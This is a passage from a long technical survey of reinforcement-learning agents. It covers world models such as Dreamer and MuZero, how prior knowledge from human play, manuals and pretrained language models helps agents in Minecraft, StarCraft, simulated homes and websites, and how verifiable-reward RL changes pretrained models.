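3. Starting from stored situations, the policy and the world model together generate imagined rollouts of 16 steps.
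4. A network called the critic learns to estimate how much discounted reward will follow each imagined state, including reward beyond the end of the rollout.
5. The policy makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. A small bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring.

The world model has a memory, $h_t$, and a compressed code for the current observation, $z_t$:

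$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The first function updates the memory with the previous code and action. The second computes the new code from the memory and the actual observation $x_t$. The third predicts the code from the memory alone, which lets the model continue when there is no real observation. The model also uses the memory and the code to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

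The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalises errors in the reconstruction, the reward and the prediction that the episode continues. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the guessed code towards the real one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves the real code towards the guess, so that the codes become easier to predict. A code with no information would be the easiest to predict. To prevent this, Dreamer ignores $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ whenever they fall below about 1.44 bits.

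Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signal makes Dreamer's internal variables useful. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of observations from shaping those variables. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. This is good evidence for LeCun's argument that an agent should learn from everything it sees.

### Atari: predicting the screen or only the score

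SimPLe, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learned to predict the next screen of an Atari game pixel by pixel and trained a policy on the predictions. With two hours of play per game, it averaged 33% of a human tester's score across 26 games, compared with 11% for the model-free method PPO. But SPR, a later model-free agent, reached 62%. SPR learns to predict its own future internal states but does not plan with a model or practise inside one, so the main benefit of prediction may come from what the network learns by predicting.

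Most of a predicted screen has no bearing on the score, and MuZero makes no attempt to predict it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the agent from three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

- The representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, $s^0$. In Atari, it receives the last 32 screens and actions.
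- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function $f$ estimates which actions are promising ($p$) and how much reward will follow ($v$).

Suppose the agent is playing Ms. Pac-Man and considers going left and then up. It applies $h$ to the recent screens, then $g$ to the result with "left", then $g$ again with "up", and then $f$ to the final hidden state. It never produces a picture. MuZero runs 50 simulations like this for each decision in Atari. Each simulation follows the actions that look best so far, with a bonus for promising actions the search has rarely tried. It then adds one new state and updates the estimates along its path. The agent favours the actions the search visited most often.

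For training, MuZero takes a stored rollout and runs $g$ through the next five actions that the agent really took. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

The three terms compare the predictions with the real reward $u$, a better-informed value $z$, and the proportion $\pi$ of search visits that went to each action. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari, it is the reward from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. No term compares the hidden state with the real screen, so the model can leave out anything that does not improve these three predictions.

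MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, although it still received the legal moves for the current position from the environment. In Go, it also played as well as an agent with a perfect model when both searched for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Compounding error therefore did little harm in Go, even though the model was trained to predict only five steps ahead. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, where the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the Atari models were less accurate.

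An earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), provides the Dreamer, SimPLe and EfficientZero scores in this table. Random play counts as 0% and a human tester's score as 100%:

| Agent | Frames per game | Length of play | Games | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 400,000 | 2 hours | 26 | 13% | 33% |
| DreamerV3 | 400,000 | 2 hours | 26 | 49% | 125% |
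| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 2 hours | 26 | 109% | 190% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days | 57 | 731% | 2,169% |
| DreamerV3 | 200 million | 39 days | 57 | 830% | 3,381% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 57 | 2,041% | 4,999% |

MuZero Reanalyze needs less new experience because it reruns its search on old rollouts with its latest network. The test conditions differ somewhat. EfficientZero resets levels early, which gives it more varied data, and DreamerV3's longer runs used a version of Atari that sometimes repeats the previous action.

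MuZero needed 50,000 times as much play as SimPLe to get its scores, and it still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. More play would not necessarily help, because all the reward and value targets are zero until the agent finds a reward, and a model that always predicts zero gets them right. Until then, its loss function does not train it to represent the key or the skull. DreamerV3, which has to reconstruct the screen, scored 1,852 in this game at 200 million frames, compared with 4,753 for a human tester.

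*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) finds that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those that generated its training data, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. This weakness would also be a handicap if the agent were given a new goal in the same game, since the best policy for that goal might be unlike any that generated the training data.

MuZero learns only what matters for reward. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, also trains the hidden state that $g$ predicts for the next step to match the one that $h$ computes from the real next screen. With this and two other changes, it passed the human median after two hours of play. Removing the matching requirement lowered its scores more than removing either of the other changes, so learning only what matters for reward apparently hurts performance when experience is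 scarce.

### DreamerV3 and the diamond

Minecraft is much closer to a rich domain than any Atari game. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated 3D world, and the game has hundreds of items. To mine a diamond, a player has to chop wood, craft progressively better tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. The whole process takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, using one graphics processor for nine days. The agent learned without human recordings or a series of easier tasks. All ten training runs found at least one diamond. None of the model-free agents in the comparison did, although the researchers had tuned two of them, IMPALA and Rainbow, for the game and ran DreamerV3 with its standard settings. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond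 in 0.4% of episodes.

The reward was less sparse than one given only for a diamond. In each episode, the agent received one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Each heart of health gained or lost added or subtracted a hundredth of a point. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, compared with 7.1 for the best model-free agent and 5.1 for PPO.

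These intermediate rewards are essential. An imagined rollout of 16 steps covers 0.8 seconds of play, and the critic has to estimate all later rewards. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so a diamond 20 minutes away counts for less than 10⁻³¹ of its value, and at the start of an episode the agent has practically no incentive to find one. It does have an incentive to find a log, because people who already knew the route to a diamond put logs on the list of rewards.

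Hafner and colleagues also modified Minecraft. Players normally break a block by holding down the mouse button for up to several seconds, which can take hundreds of steps. An untrained agent that picks among 25 actions at random has a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁹ of holding the button for 400 steps. The researchers write that the agent could never discover this behavior without some prior about how people use computers, so they made blocks break within a few steps. They also made the jump key stay down for 200 milliseconds, limited how far the camera could tilt, and fixed a bug that ended episodes before the agent could pick up its diamond.

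DreamerV3 also received some ready-made concepts. Its input included its health, its hunger and a count of every item it carried, along with a 64 by 64 pixel image. It crafted each tool with a single action, whereas human players arrange the ingredients in a menu. The model-free agents had the same help. DreamerV3 still had to learn what trees, caves and ore look like, how to reach them and how to stay alive. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a network can learn to see and move in a varied world from interaction alone, but weaker evidence that it could discover what tools are for, because the designers had named the tools and rewarded each one.

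Learning a world model did not solve the problem of exploration either. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports results on Deep Sea, a test much like the combination lock. DreamerV3 scored 0 out of 1, while Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free agent from 2016 with directed exploration, scored 1. In Minecraft, the twelve rewards removed much of the need for directed exploration.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

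Dreamer 4 trains for Minecraft without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including mouse movements and key presses. The world model first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting a log. Finally, it practised these tasks by RL inside the world model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* compares this procedure to how developers train language models.

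Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had more time per episode but played a harder version of the game. It had to craft items through the on-screen menus with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and it did not receive a list of what it was carrying. It learned from the recordings to hold down the mouse button, which DreamerV3 could not have discovered. A fixed list of prompts also helped it by specifying what to obtain next.

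During the RL stage, Hafner and colleagues trained only the two small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward, and left the large model unchanged. Training the whole network helped only slightly more. RL helped most with the hardest items and made the agent faster. We would expect these results if shaping behaviour takes little training once a network has the right concepts. But the agent had already learned to imitate competent play from the recordings, so the experiment cannot separate the value of concepts from the value of good habits.

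Hafner and colleagues also trained an imitation agent from Gemma 3, Google's model for text and images, which was trained with far more data and computation. This agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The agent built on the Minecraft world model did better even before RL, so for this task a few thousand hours of relevant video helped more than a vast amount of general pretraining.

The world model learned mostly from video alone, and needed the players' actions for only a small part of it to learn what the controls do. The researchers kept all the video but provided the actions for only 100 hours of it. On a scale where 0% is the quality of a model trained without actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all of them, this model's predictions of what an action would do scored 85% on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. If this holds outside Minecraft, agents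 could learn a great deal from ordinary web video.

The model is still far from a copy of the game. Its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the simulated inventory sometimes change for no reason. But a person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 for the best earlier Minecraft model in the test.

### Similar robots, opposite results

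A method that does well on one benchmark can fail on another that looks almost the same. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) tested MBPO on simulated robots in OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, which use the same physics engine and include similar tasks. MBPO trains on real experience and short simulated continuations of it. On six Gym tasks, it did at least as well as the model-free method it builds on, and often much better. With the same settings, it never did better than a random policy on six of 15 Control Suite tasks.

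When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the simulated data, the same agent began to learn immediately. ALM, which practises in a compressed state and explores differently, also failed on six Control Suite tasks and recovered without simulated data. Practising in the model was therefore worse for both agents than having no model.

Inaccurate predictions are the main suspected cause of MBPO's failures in the Control Suite. In the Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the quantity it was predicting. In the Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed, the error stayed above 25%, and for a one-legged hopper it was above 100%. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. Shorter branches cannot fix this, because MBPO was already simulating only one step at a time. Several newer techniques for improving the model or stabilising training did not fix it consistently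 either.

These failures probably do not result from missing concepts, because the agents received the robots' positions and speeds directly and the model-free version learned from the same inputs. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the gap fundamental, but they also note that DreamerV3 does very well on the Control Suite. The problem therefore lies in how particular methods learn and use their models, and does not affect every agent that trains inside a learned model.

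This failure went largely unnoticed for years. MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that had tested it on the Control Suite. Computing time may have been one reason, since producing just one of their graphs with the original code would have taken more than 100 days on a graphics processor.

### What carries over to new tasks

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, which is a major practical advance. But it trained a new network for each task, so nothing it learned about ladders in one Atari game could be used in the next. Hafner and colleagues leave building a single world model for many domains to future work.

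These agents do generalise within a game. DreamerV3 found diamonds in worlds it had never visited, and it did well on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. It also learned a little language in a task from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, where the agent reads a short description and has to pick the matching object. After 100 million frames, DreamerV3 matched the score that IMPALA, a model-free agent, reached after 10 billion. An agent can therefore learn to connect words to objects through reward and observation alone, but DreamerV3 needed weeks' worth of play to learn a small vocabulary that was useful only in that environment.

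The best evidence of wider transfer comes from Dreamer 4. Minecraft has a main world and two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, whose landscapes and blocks look quite different. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three but included the players' actions only for the main world. In the other two, the model still learned 76% or 80%, depending on the measure, of what it would have learned from the players' actions there. But when they left out video of the Nether, the model predicted that dimension poorly. It could apply what it had learned about the controls to new surroundings, but it needed video to learn what those surroundings were like.

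*Embodied Graph* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a successor, the Relational World Model, which represents the world as objects and relations to learn more from limited experience. It predicts how each object will change and how changes spread between related objects. In the paper's Minecraft tests, it was the only agent to find diamonds within 5 million steps, a twentieth of the steps DreamerV3 originally used. But the agent started with the tools it needed, which removes most of the twelve milestones, and blocks again broke faster than normal. A separate network picked out the objects in each image. The design resembles the taxi agent with its list of object classes, except that here a network learns which objects matter.

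Wu and colleagues also applied their world model to websites, where it predicts how buttons, text fields and other elements will respond to a click or a typed entry. On these sites, one pretrained language model proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a second pretrained model decides which to take.

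## Comparisons of agents with and without prior knowledge

DreamerV3 and MuZero started every new task with a randomly initialized network, so their scores don't measure how much prior knowledge would have helped. Other studies test this by keeping the task the same and varying what the player knows beforehand. Prior knowledge usually helped, often enormously. But in most of these studies it included habits of action as well as concepts, and some of the benefit had little to do with the content of that knowledge.

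### People playing a game without familiar objects

All adults have prior knowledge, but researchers can redraw a video game so that this knowledge no longer applies. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids spikes and monsters to fetch a key and open a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players and told them nothing about the goal.

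| What the new version hid or changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What each object is, by swapping pictures (ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces one can use, and which of them are alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
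| What each object is, and where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door because they knew what a key is for. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players followed that order.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating, matters more than specific knowledge about keys or spikes. Their design makes this hard to judge, because the version that hid the objects' locations also hid their identities. Hiding identities added 2.5 minutes, and hiding locations as well added another 3.4. Hiding the usable surfaces added 2.9 minutes, and making those surfaces all look different added another 2.9. Removing each of the four kinds of knowledge therefore added roughly the same amount of time.

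To test whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave smaller versions to an RL agent that had no prior knowledge and was programmed to seek surprising outcomes. The agent needed about 4 million actions to finish the ordinary small game. Hiding objects, identities or usable surfaces did not slow it significantly. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. These averages include only the runs in which the agent finished.

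The study probably understates how much people rely on prior knowledge. So many players gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Those who finished still knew that games have goals, that things fall, and that the left arrow moves a character left. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or just under a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes on the hardest version of the large game is about 60,000 actions, far fewer than the RL agent needed for the small one.

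Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed they had to reach the princess, and ended the game without finding rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Minecraft and StarCraft without human examples

Researchers can remove a neural network's prior knowledge completely by starting from random weights. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this with an agent that played Minecraft using the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

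Web videos of Minecraft don't show which keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. The network then labelled 70,000 hours of web video with actions, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play.

"Video PreTraining (VPT)" used RL to teach agents to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft within ten minutes, with a reward for each item along the way. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward in 1.3 million episodes and never learned to collect logs reliably. To get one log, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that presses it at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

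The agent that started from the imitation network earned a reward of about 13. It mined iron ore and built furnaces, but never learned to smelt the ore. A third agent started from the same network after further training on videos of the opening minutes of the game. It earned a reward of 25, found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%.

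The extra videos only made the third agent better at early skills that the second agent already had. Before RL began, it collected 4.3 times as many logs and made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. The second agent had trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it may well have had some concept of smelting. Baker and colleagues think it failed because it was too unlikely to try smelting. This fits the theory that RL needs a policy that already succeeds occasionally, and suggests that having a concept is not enough.

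RL could also erase the agent's prior knowledge. Baker and colleagues normally penalised the agent for straying from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. Without this penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and was still making only simple wooden items. While learning to chop trees, it apparently forgot skills it would need later but had not yet been rewarded for.

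Comparing the agent with one that starts from random weights is a fair test of the value of pretraining as a whole, but pretraining taught the agent what to do as well as what things are. Baker and colleagues present this as an advantage over training on video prediction, which would teach the agent only how to represent the game. RL also required a lot of play. The 1.3 million episodes add up to about 217,000 hours, three times the total length of the videos.

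DeepMind ran a similar test with AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against versions of itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained smaller versions that used human games in different ways. They rated each on the Elo scale, on which a bot that does nothing scores 0:

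| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" bot had an Elo rating of 418. By the standard Elo formula, the agent trained without human games would beat that bot about once in six games and the best agent in the table about once in 3,000.

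As in Minecraft, a good starting point helped much less if RL was free to move away from it. Adding RL alone to imitation gained only 84 points, and the penalty for moving away from the starting point added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it has not learned to use them. Ordinary trial and error therefore teaches it to avoid aircraft, but the human games kept agents trying such strategies.

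The AlphaStar comparison is better evidence for the value of human strategies than for the claim about missing concepts. Every version of AlphaStar received a list of the visible units and their attributes, so none had to learn what a unit was. The test also used only one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races, and stopped after 10 billion steps. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games, but its designers rewarded it for intermediate achievements, whereas AlphaStar's basic reward was for winning. Human data may have helped AlphaStar partly by making up for this sparse reward.

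### Reading the manual

Unlike a recording, a game manual gives advice without showing anyone play. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) gave an agent the official manual for Civilization II, a strategy game in which players found cities and conquer their neighbours. The manual has 2,083 sentences, including advice to build cities on grassland or plains near a river.

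Before each move, the agent simulated 500 short continuations of the game. For each possible action, it picked the sentence that seemed most relevant, guessed which words described the situation and which described an action, and used those words to estimate how good the action was. The scores of the simulated games were its only feedback on whether it had read correctly. A standard parser supplied the grammar of each sentence, but nobody told the agent what the words meant.

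The agent with the manual won 53.7% of games against the built-in opponent within 100 steps. A similar network without text won 26.1%, and a simpler model without text won 17.3%. In full-length games, the agent with the manual won 65.4%, while the better agent without it won 31.5%.

Branavan and colleagues also shuffled all the words in the manual, which destroyed its advice but kept the agent's number of internal variables the same. This agent won 40.3% of its games. About half of the intact manual's 27.6-point gain over the network without text therefore came from something other than the manual's meaning, such as the extra variables. The other 13.4 points are the best estimate of how much the advice helped.

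All the agents ran their simulations in the real game, so they already had an exact world model. The manual could only help them interpret the outcomes and decide which moves to simulate. It still helped when every agent had the same computing time per move. So even with an exact model, an agent that cannot search very far can benefit from knowledge that guides its search.

### Language models in simulated homes

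A language model is pretrained on far more text than one manual. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps in VirtualHome, a simulated house where an agent carries out requests such as putting two apples in the fridge. They trained both GPT-2 and an identical network that started from random weights on 20,000 demonstrations.

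The randomly initialized network completed 90.8% of requests like those in training, slightly more than the pretrained network's 87.6%. On new combinations, such as putting a plate in the fridge when plates and fridges had appeared only separately in training, the pretrained network completed 58.2% and the randomly initialized one 47.0%. Pretraining therefore helped the network combine familiar things in new ways, but it did not improve performance on tasks like those in training.

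Li and colleagues also replaced every word with an unrelated one, which turned "fork on table" into nonsense. With 500 demonstrations, GPT-2 did a little worse on the nonsense version than on the ordinary one, at 18.6% against 22.2%. With 20,000, it did just as well on the nonsense version, at 58.8%. GPT-2 never received the word "fork" in that version, so its success there can't have come from what it knew about forks or other household objects. Something more general must have carried over from pretraining, such as a way of relating the items in a sequence to each other.

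Almost all of these results come from imitation. When Li and colleagues trained the same policy network with PPO and no demonstrations, it never completed a task. They had more success when the agent explored, a hand-written program relabelled its failed attempts with goals that those attempts had achieved, and the agent then imitated them. After this training, the agent completed 46.7% of ordinary requests and 25.5% of new combinations, and PPO then raised these to 53.7% and 27.8%. The main obstacle to RL here was that the agent had no successes to learn from.

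In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used RL from the beginning. Their agent, LLaRP, controls a simulated robot that has a camera and tidies houses it has never visited. They left LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, unchanged and used RL to train only the small networks that fed images into it and turned its output into actions. For comparison, they trained a 2-billion-parameter network of the same design from scratch.

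Both agents practised on 150,000 instructions. The pretrained one finished learning in under 100 million steps, while the other needed about 500 million. They then faced new kinds of instruction:

| Instructions | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 99% | 90% |
| Rephrased | 92% | 59% |
| With new objects | 95% | 58% |
| Naming an object by its appearance ("round red fruit") | 26% | 3% |
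| Implying an object ("a screw is loose") | 34% | 4% |
| With a condition ("if the fridge is open...") | 39% | 1% |
| Asking for every object of one kind | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all unfamiliar kinds of instruction | 42% | 17% |

One would expect this pattern if missing concepts were the problem. The network without prior training learned the training tasks nearly as well, but it could link screwdrivers to tightening screws only if an instruction had covered that connection.

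However, the comparison favours the pretrained agent in some ways. Its network was more than three times as large, though a 13-billion-parameter version scored only 4 points higher than the 7-billion one, so size probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The agent trained from scratch was also unstable, with sudden drops in performance. Both agents chose from 70 ready-made skills such as "pick up the apple", so neither had to learn to grasp or steer. These skills also named the objects, and they removed most of the difficulty of exploring.

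Another test makes the role of concepts less certain. Szot and colleagues trained both designs separately on each of 55 Atari games. The design with LLaMA did better on 43 of them, and its typical scores were three to four times as high. LLaMA had learned only from text, which seems unlikely to have taught it to interpret the pixels of Pong. As with the nonsense words, pretraining seems to help in some way other than providing knowledge about the task. It might simply make a large network easier to train.

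The agent also did not always use what LLaMA knew. It often wandered when asked for a "yellow round fruit", although a language model can easily connect that phrase with a lemon. It tended to act on instructions that began "if the fridge is open" without first looking at the fridge, so some of its 39% may have been luck.

### CALM and reasoning in words

In these experiments, RL on top of a prior worked best when the agent chose from a few sensible actions. CALM, Yao's agent for text adventure games, shows that having such a short list is not always enough. A GPT-2 model trained on transcripts of people playing these games proposed a few commands for each scene, such as "open mailbox". A second network used RL to learn which command to choose.

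A text game accepts almost any combination of its verbs and nouns, and GPT-2 greatly reduced the number of these commands the agent had to consider. Even so, the agent averaged only about 9% of the maximum score across 28 games after long training on each one.

This is weaker evidence against the claim about missing concepts than it seems, because only CALM's GPT-2 was pretrained, and it did not change during RL. The network that learned from reward started from random weights, so it had to learn from scratch how the words in each scene related to the score. Pretraining therefore narrowed the search but gave the learner none of the concepts. LLaRP is a better test of whether the concepts help, because its learning parts build on the language model's internal variables.

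Yao's own explanation is that CALM could not reason before it acted. In 2022 Yao and colleagues tested this idea with ReAct, a way of prompting a language model to write its thoughts between actions. They used PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, and changed only the worked examples in its prompt. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, PaLM completed at best 45% of tasks when the examples contained only actions, and 71% when they also contained thoughts. An earlier agent trained on many demonstrations completed 37%.

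Both conditions used the same model, so the difference cannot come from having more concepts. But the examples with thoughts also contained extra information, such as how to break a task into parts and where to look for a lamp. PaLM was also several hundred times as large as GPT-2, and the experiment involved no RL. The result shows that reasoning in words helps a capable model, but not that CALM would have succeeded if GPT-2 had written down its thoughts.

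Yao and colleagues also built *WebShop* (2022), a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. PaLM succeeded 30% of the time when given examples of actions alone, and 40% when the examples also included thoughts. An agent trained on demonstrations and then by RL succeeded 29% of the time.

### Web agents in 2017 and in 2025

OpenAI tried to train web agents long before it had a capable language model. Its 2016 Universe project let agents use games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. World of Bits, a 2017 paper by researchers from Stanford and OpenAI, included MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks such as ticking certain boxes or choosing a date. Its agents learned first from human demonstrations and then through RL. World of Bits concluded that they could perform adequately on these tasks but remained far behind people.

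Better exploration helped a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) describes an agent that turns each demonstration into a loose plan, such as "click a checkbox, then click a button", and explores only actions that fit the plan. When a task required ticking up to six boxes, an agent trained by imitation and then RL succeeded 98% of the time. With 5 to 12 boxes, that agent never succeeded, while the agent with loose plans succeeded 84% of the time. When the instructions used synonyms for the labels on the boxes, exploring with loose plans raised success from 51% to 94%.

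On these small tasks, some failures that seemed to come from missing concepts came from poor exploration. But in another test, agents trained on at most three boxes had to tick up to six, and both methods succeeded 64% of the time. Better exploration did not help the agent apply what it had learned to a longer version of the same task, which is consistent with exploration and generalisation being separate problems.

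Success on MiniWoB is also weak evidence that an agent can handle ordinary websites. *WebShop* points out that MiniWoB tasks do not require long sequences of decisions across several pages, and that agents act through individual clicks and keystrokes, which makes larger tasks impractical.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who worked on Universe's web agents, told Patel that the project came "way too early". An agent that clicks and types at random uses a huge amount of computing power and finds too little reward to learn from. Karpathy argues that the agents lacked good internal representations, which developers now get from language pretraining before they start RL.

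This account combines two of the rival explanations, that sparse rewards prevented the agents from learning and that the agents lacked the representations that would have let them find rewards. Karpathy also distinguishes the knowledge that pretraining provides from the general procedures it provides for learning and solving problems. He suspects that models rely too heavily on the knowledge and might be better agents with less of it. The experiments with nonsense words and Atari fit this distinction, since the pretrained networks did better even where their knowledge of the world could hardly apply.

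OpenAI returned to the problem with ChatGPT agent in 2025, and codenamed the part that operates a computer "World of Bits 2". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the developer Issa Fulford said that a model must be able to complete basic tasks before RL begins. The RL data are tiny compared with the pretraining data. During RL, the agent receives its tools and a set of difficult tasks, tries things out on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, and gets a reward for good results.

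The contrast between 2017 and 2025 is the most vivid evidence for the value of pretraining, but it is not a controlled comparison. Casey Chu, another member of the team, estimated that training used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as in 2017. The networks, training algorithms, tasks and grading methods had changed too. An agent that started with random weights might also have improved with that much computing power, though it probably would not have got far on ordinary websites, because it would rarely find a long sequence of correct clicks by chance.

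More recent experiments compare agents built on pretrained language models. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) uses WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Before RL, the language model was trained to imitate successful rollouts. The 9,460 available rollouts came from scripts that people had written by hand for each type of task, so hand-coded rules helped produce the agent's starting policy. Imitation training and RL together raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 6.1% to 33.9% on a selection of the tasks.

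RL without prior training on demonstrations did not improve the model. Its commands were often incomplete, so it rarely earned a reward. Its pretraining data had presumably mentioned shopping carts and search boxes many times, but the model could not reliably issue commands in the required form. A modest number of demonstrations taught it this habit, so not everything that pretraining and demonstrations provide should be counted as concepts.

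WebGym (2026) tests whether what an agent learns on some websites helps on others. It collected nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites and used RL to train a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. On websites that did not appear in training, the model's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. The agents of 2017 had shown no comparable transfer, but because WebGym's model was already pretrained, the result does not show how much of the transfer comes from pretraining and how much from practising on so many sites.

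## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

WebGym's agent had learned from text and images before it practised on websites. If shaping behaviour takes little training once a model has the concepts, RL should change the model only a little, mostly by making it do reliably what it already does sometimes. Researchers have tested this since 2025, usually on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The results of short training runs largely fit the prediction. Longer runs, and runs on well-chosen tasks, can also produce abilities that the base model doesn't show in hundreds of attempts, and people disagree about whether those abilities are new.

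### Training with a checkable reward

Suppose a model has to solve a maths problem whose answer the developers know. One round of RLVR has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
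3. The algorithm calculates how much better or worse each solution did than the rest. In GRPO, this advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation.
4. The algorithm changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes solution $y_i$ to problem $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of its logarithm is the direction of weight change that raises that logarithm fastest. Methods of this kind are called policy-gradient methods. If two of the eight solutions are right, each has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. The update therefore makes every token in the two correct solutions more likely, including tokens in any mistaken steps that the model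 later corrected.

During reinforcement learning, the model learns only from solutions it writes itself. A method it never tries can't earn a reward, so one would expect RL to select among abilities the model already has.

### Giving the base model more attempts

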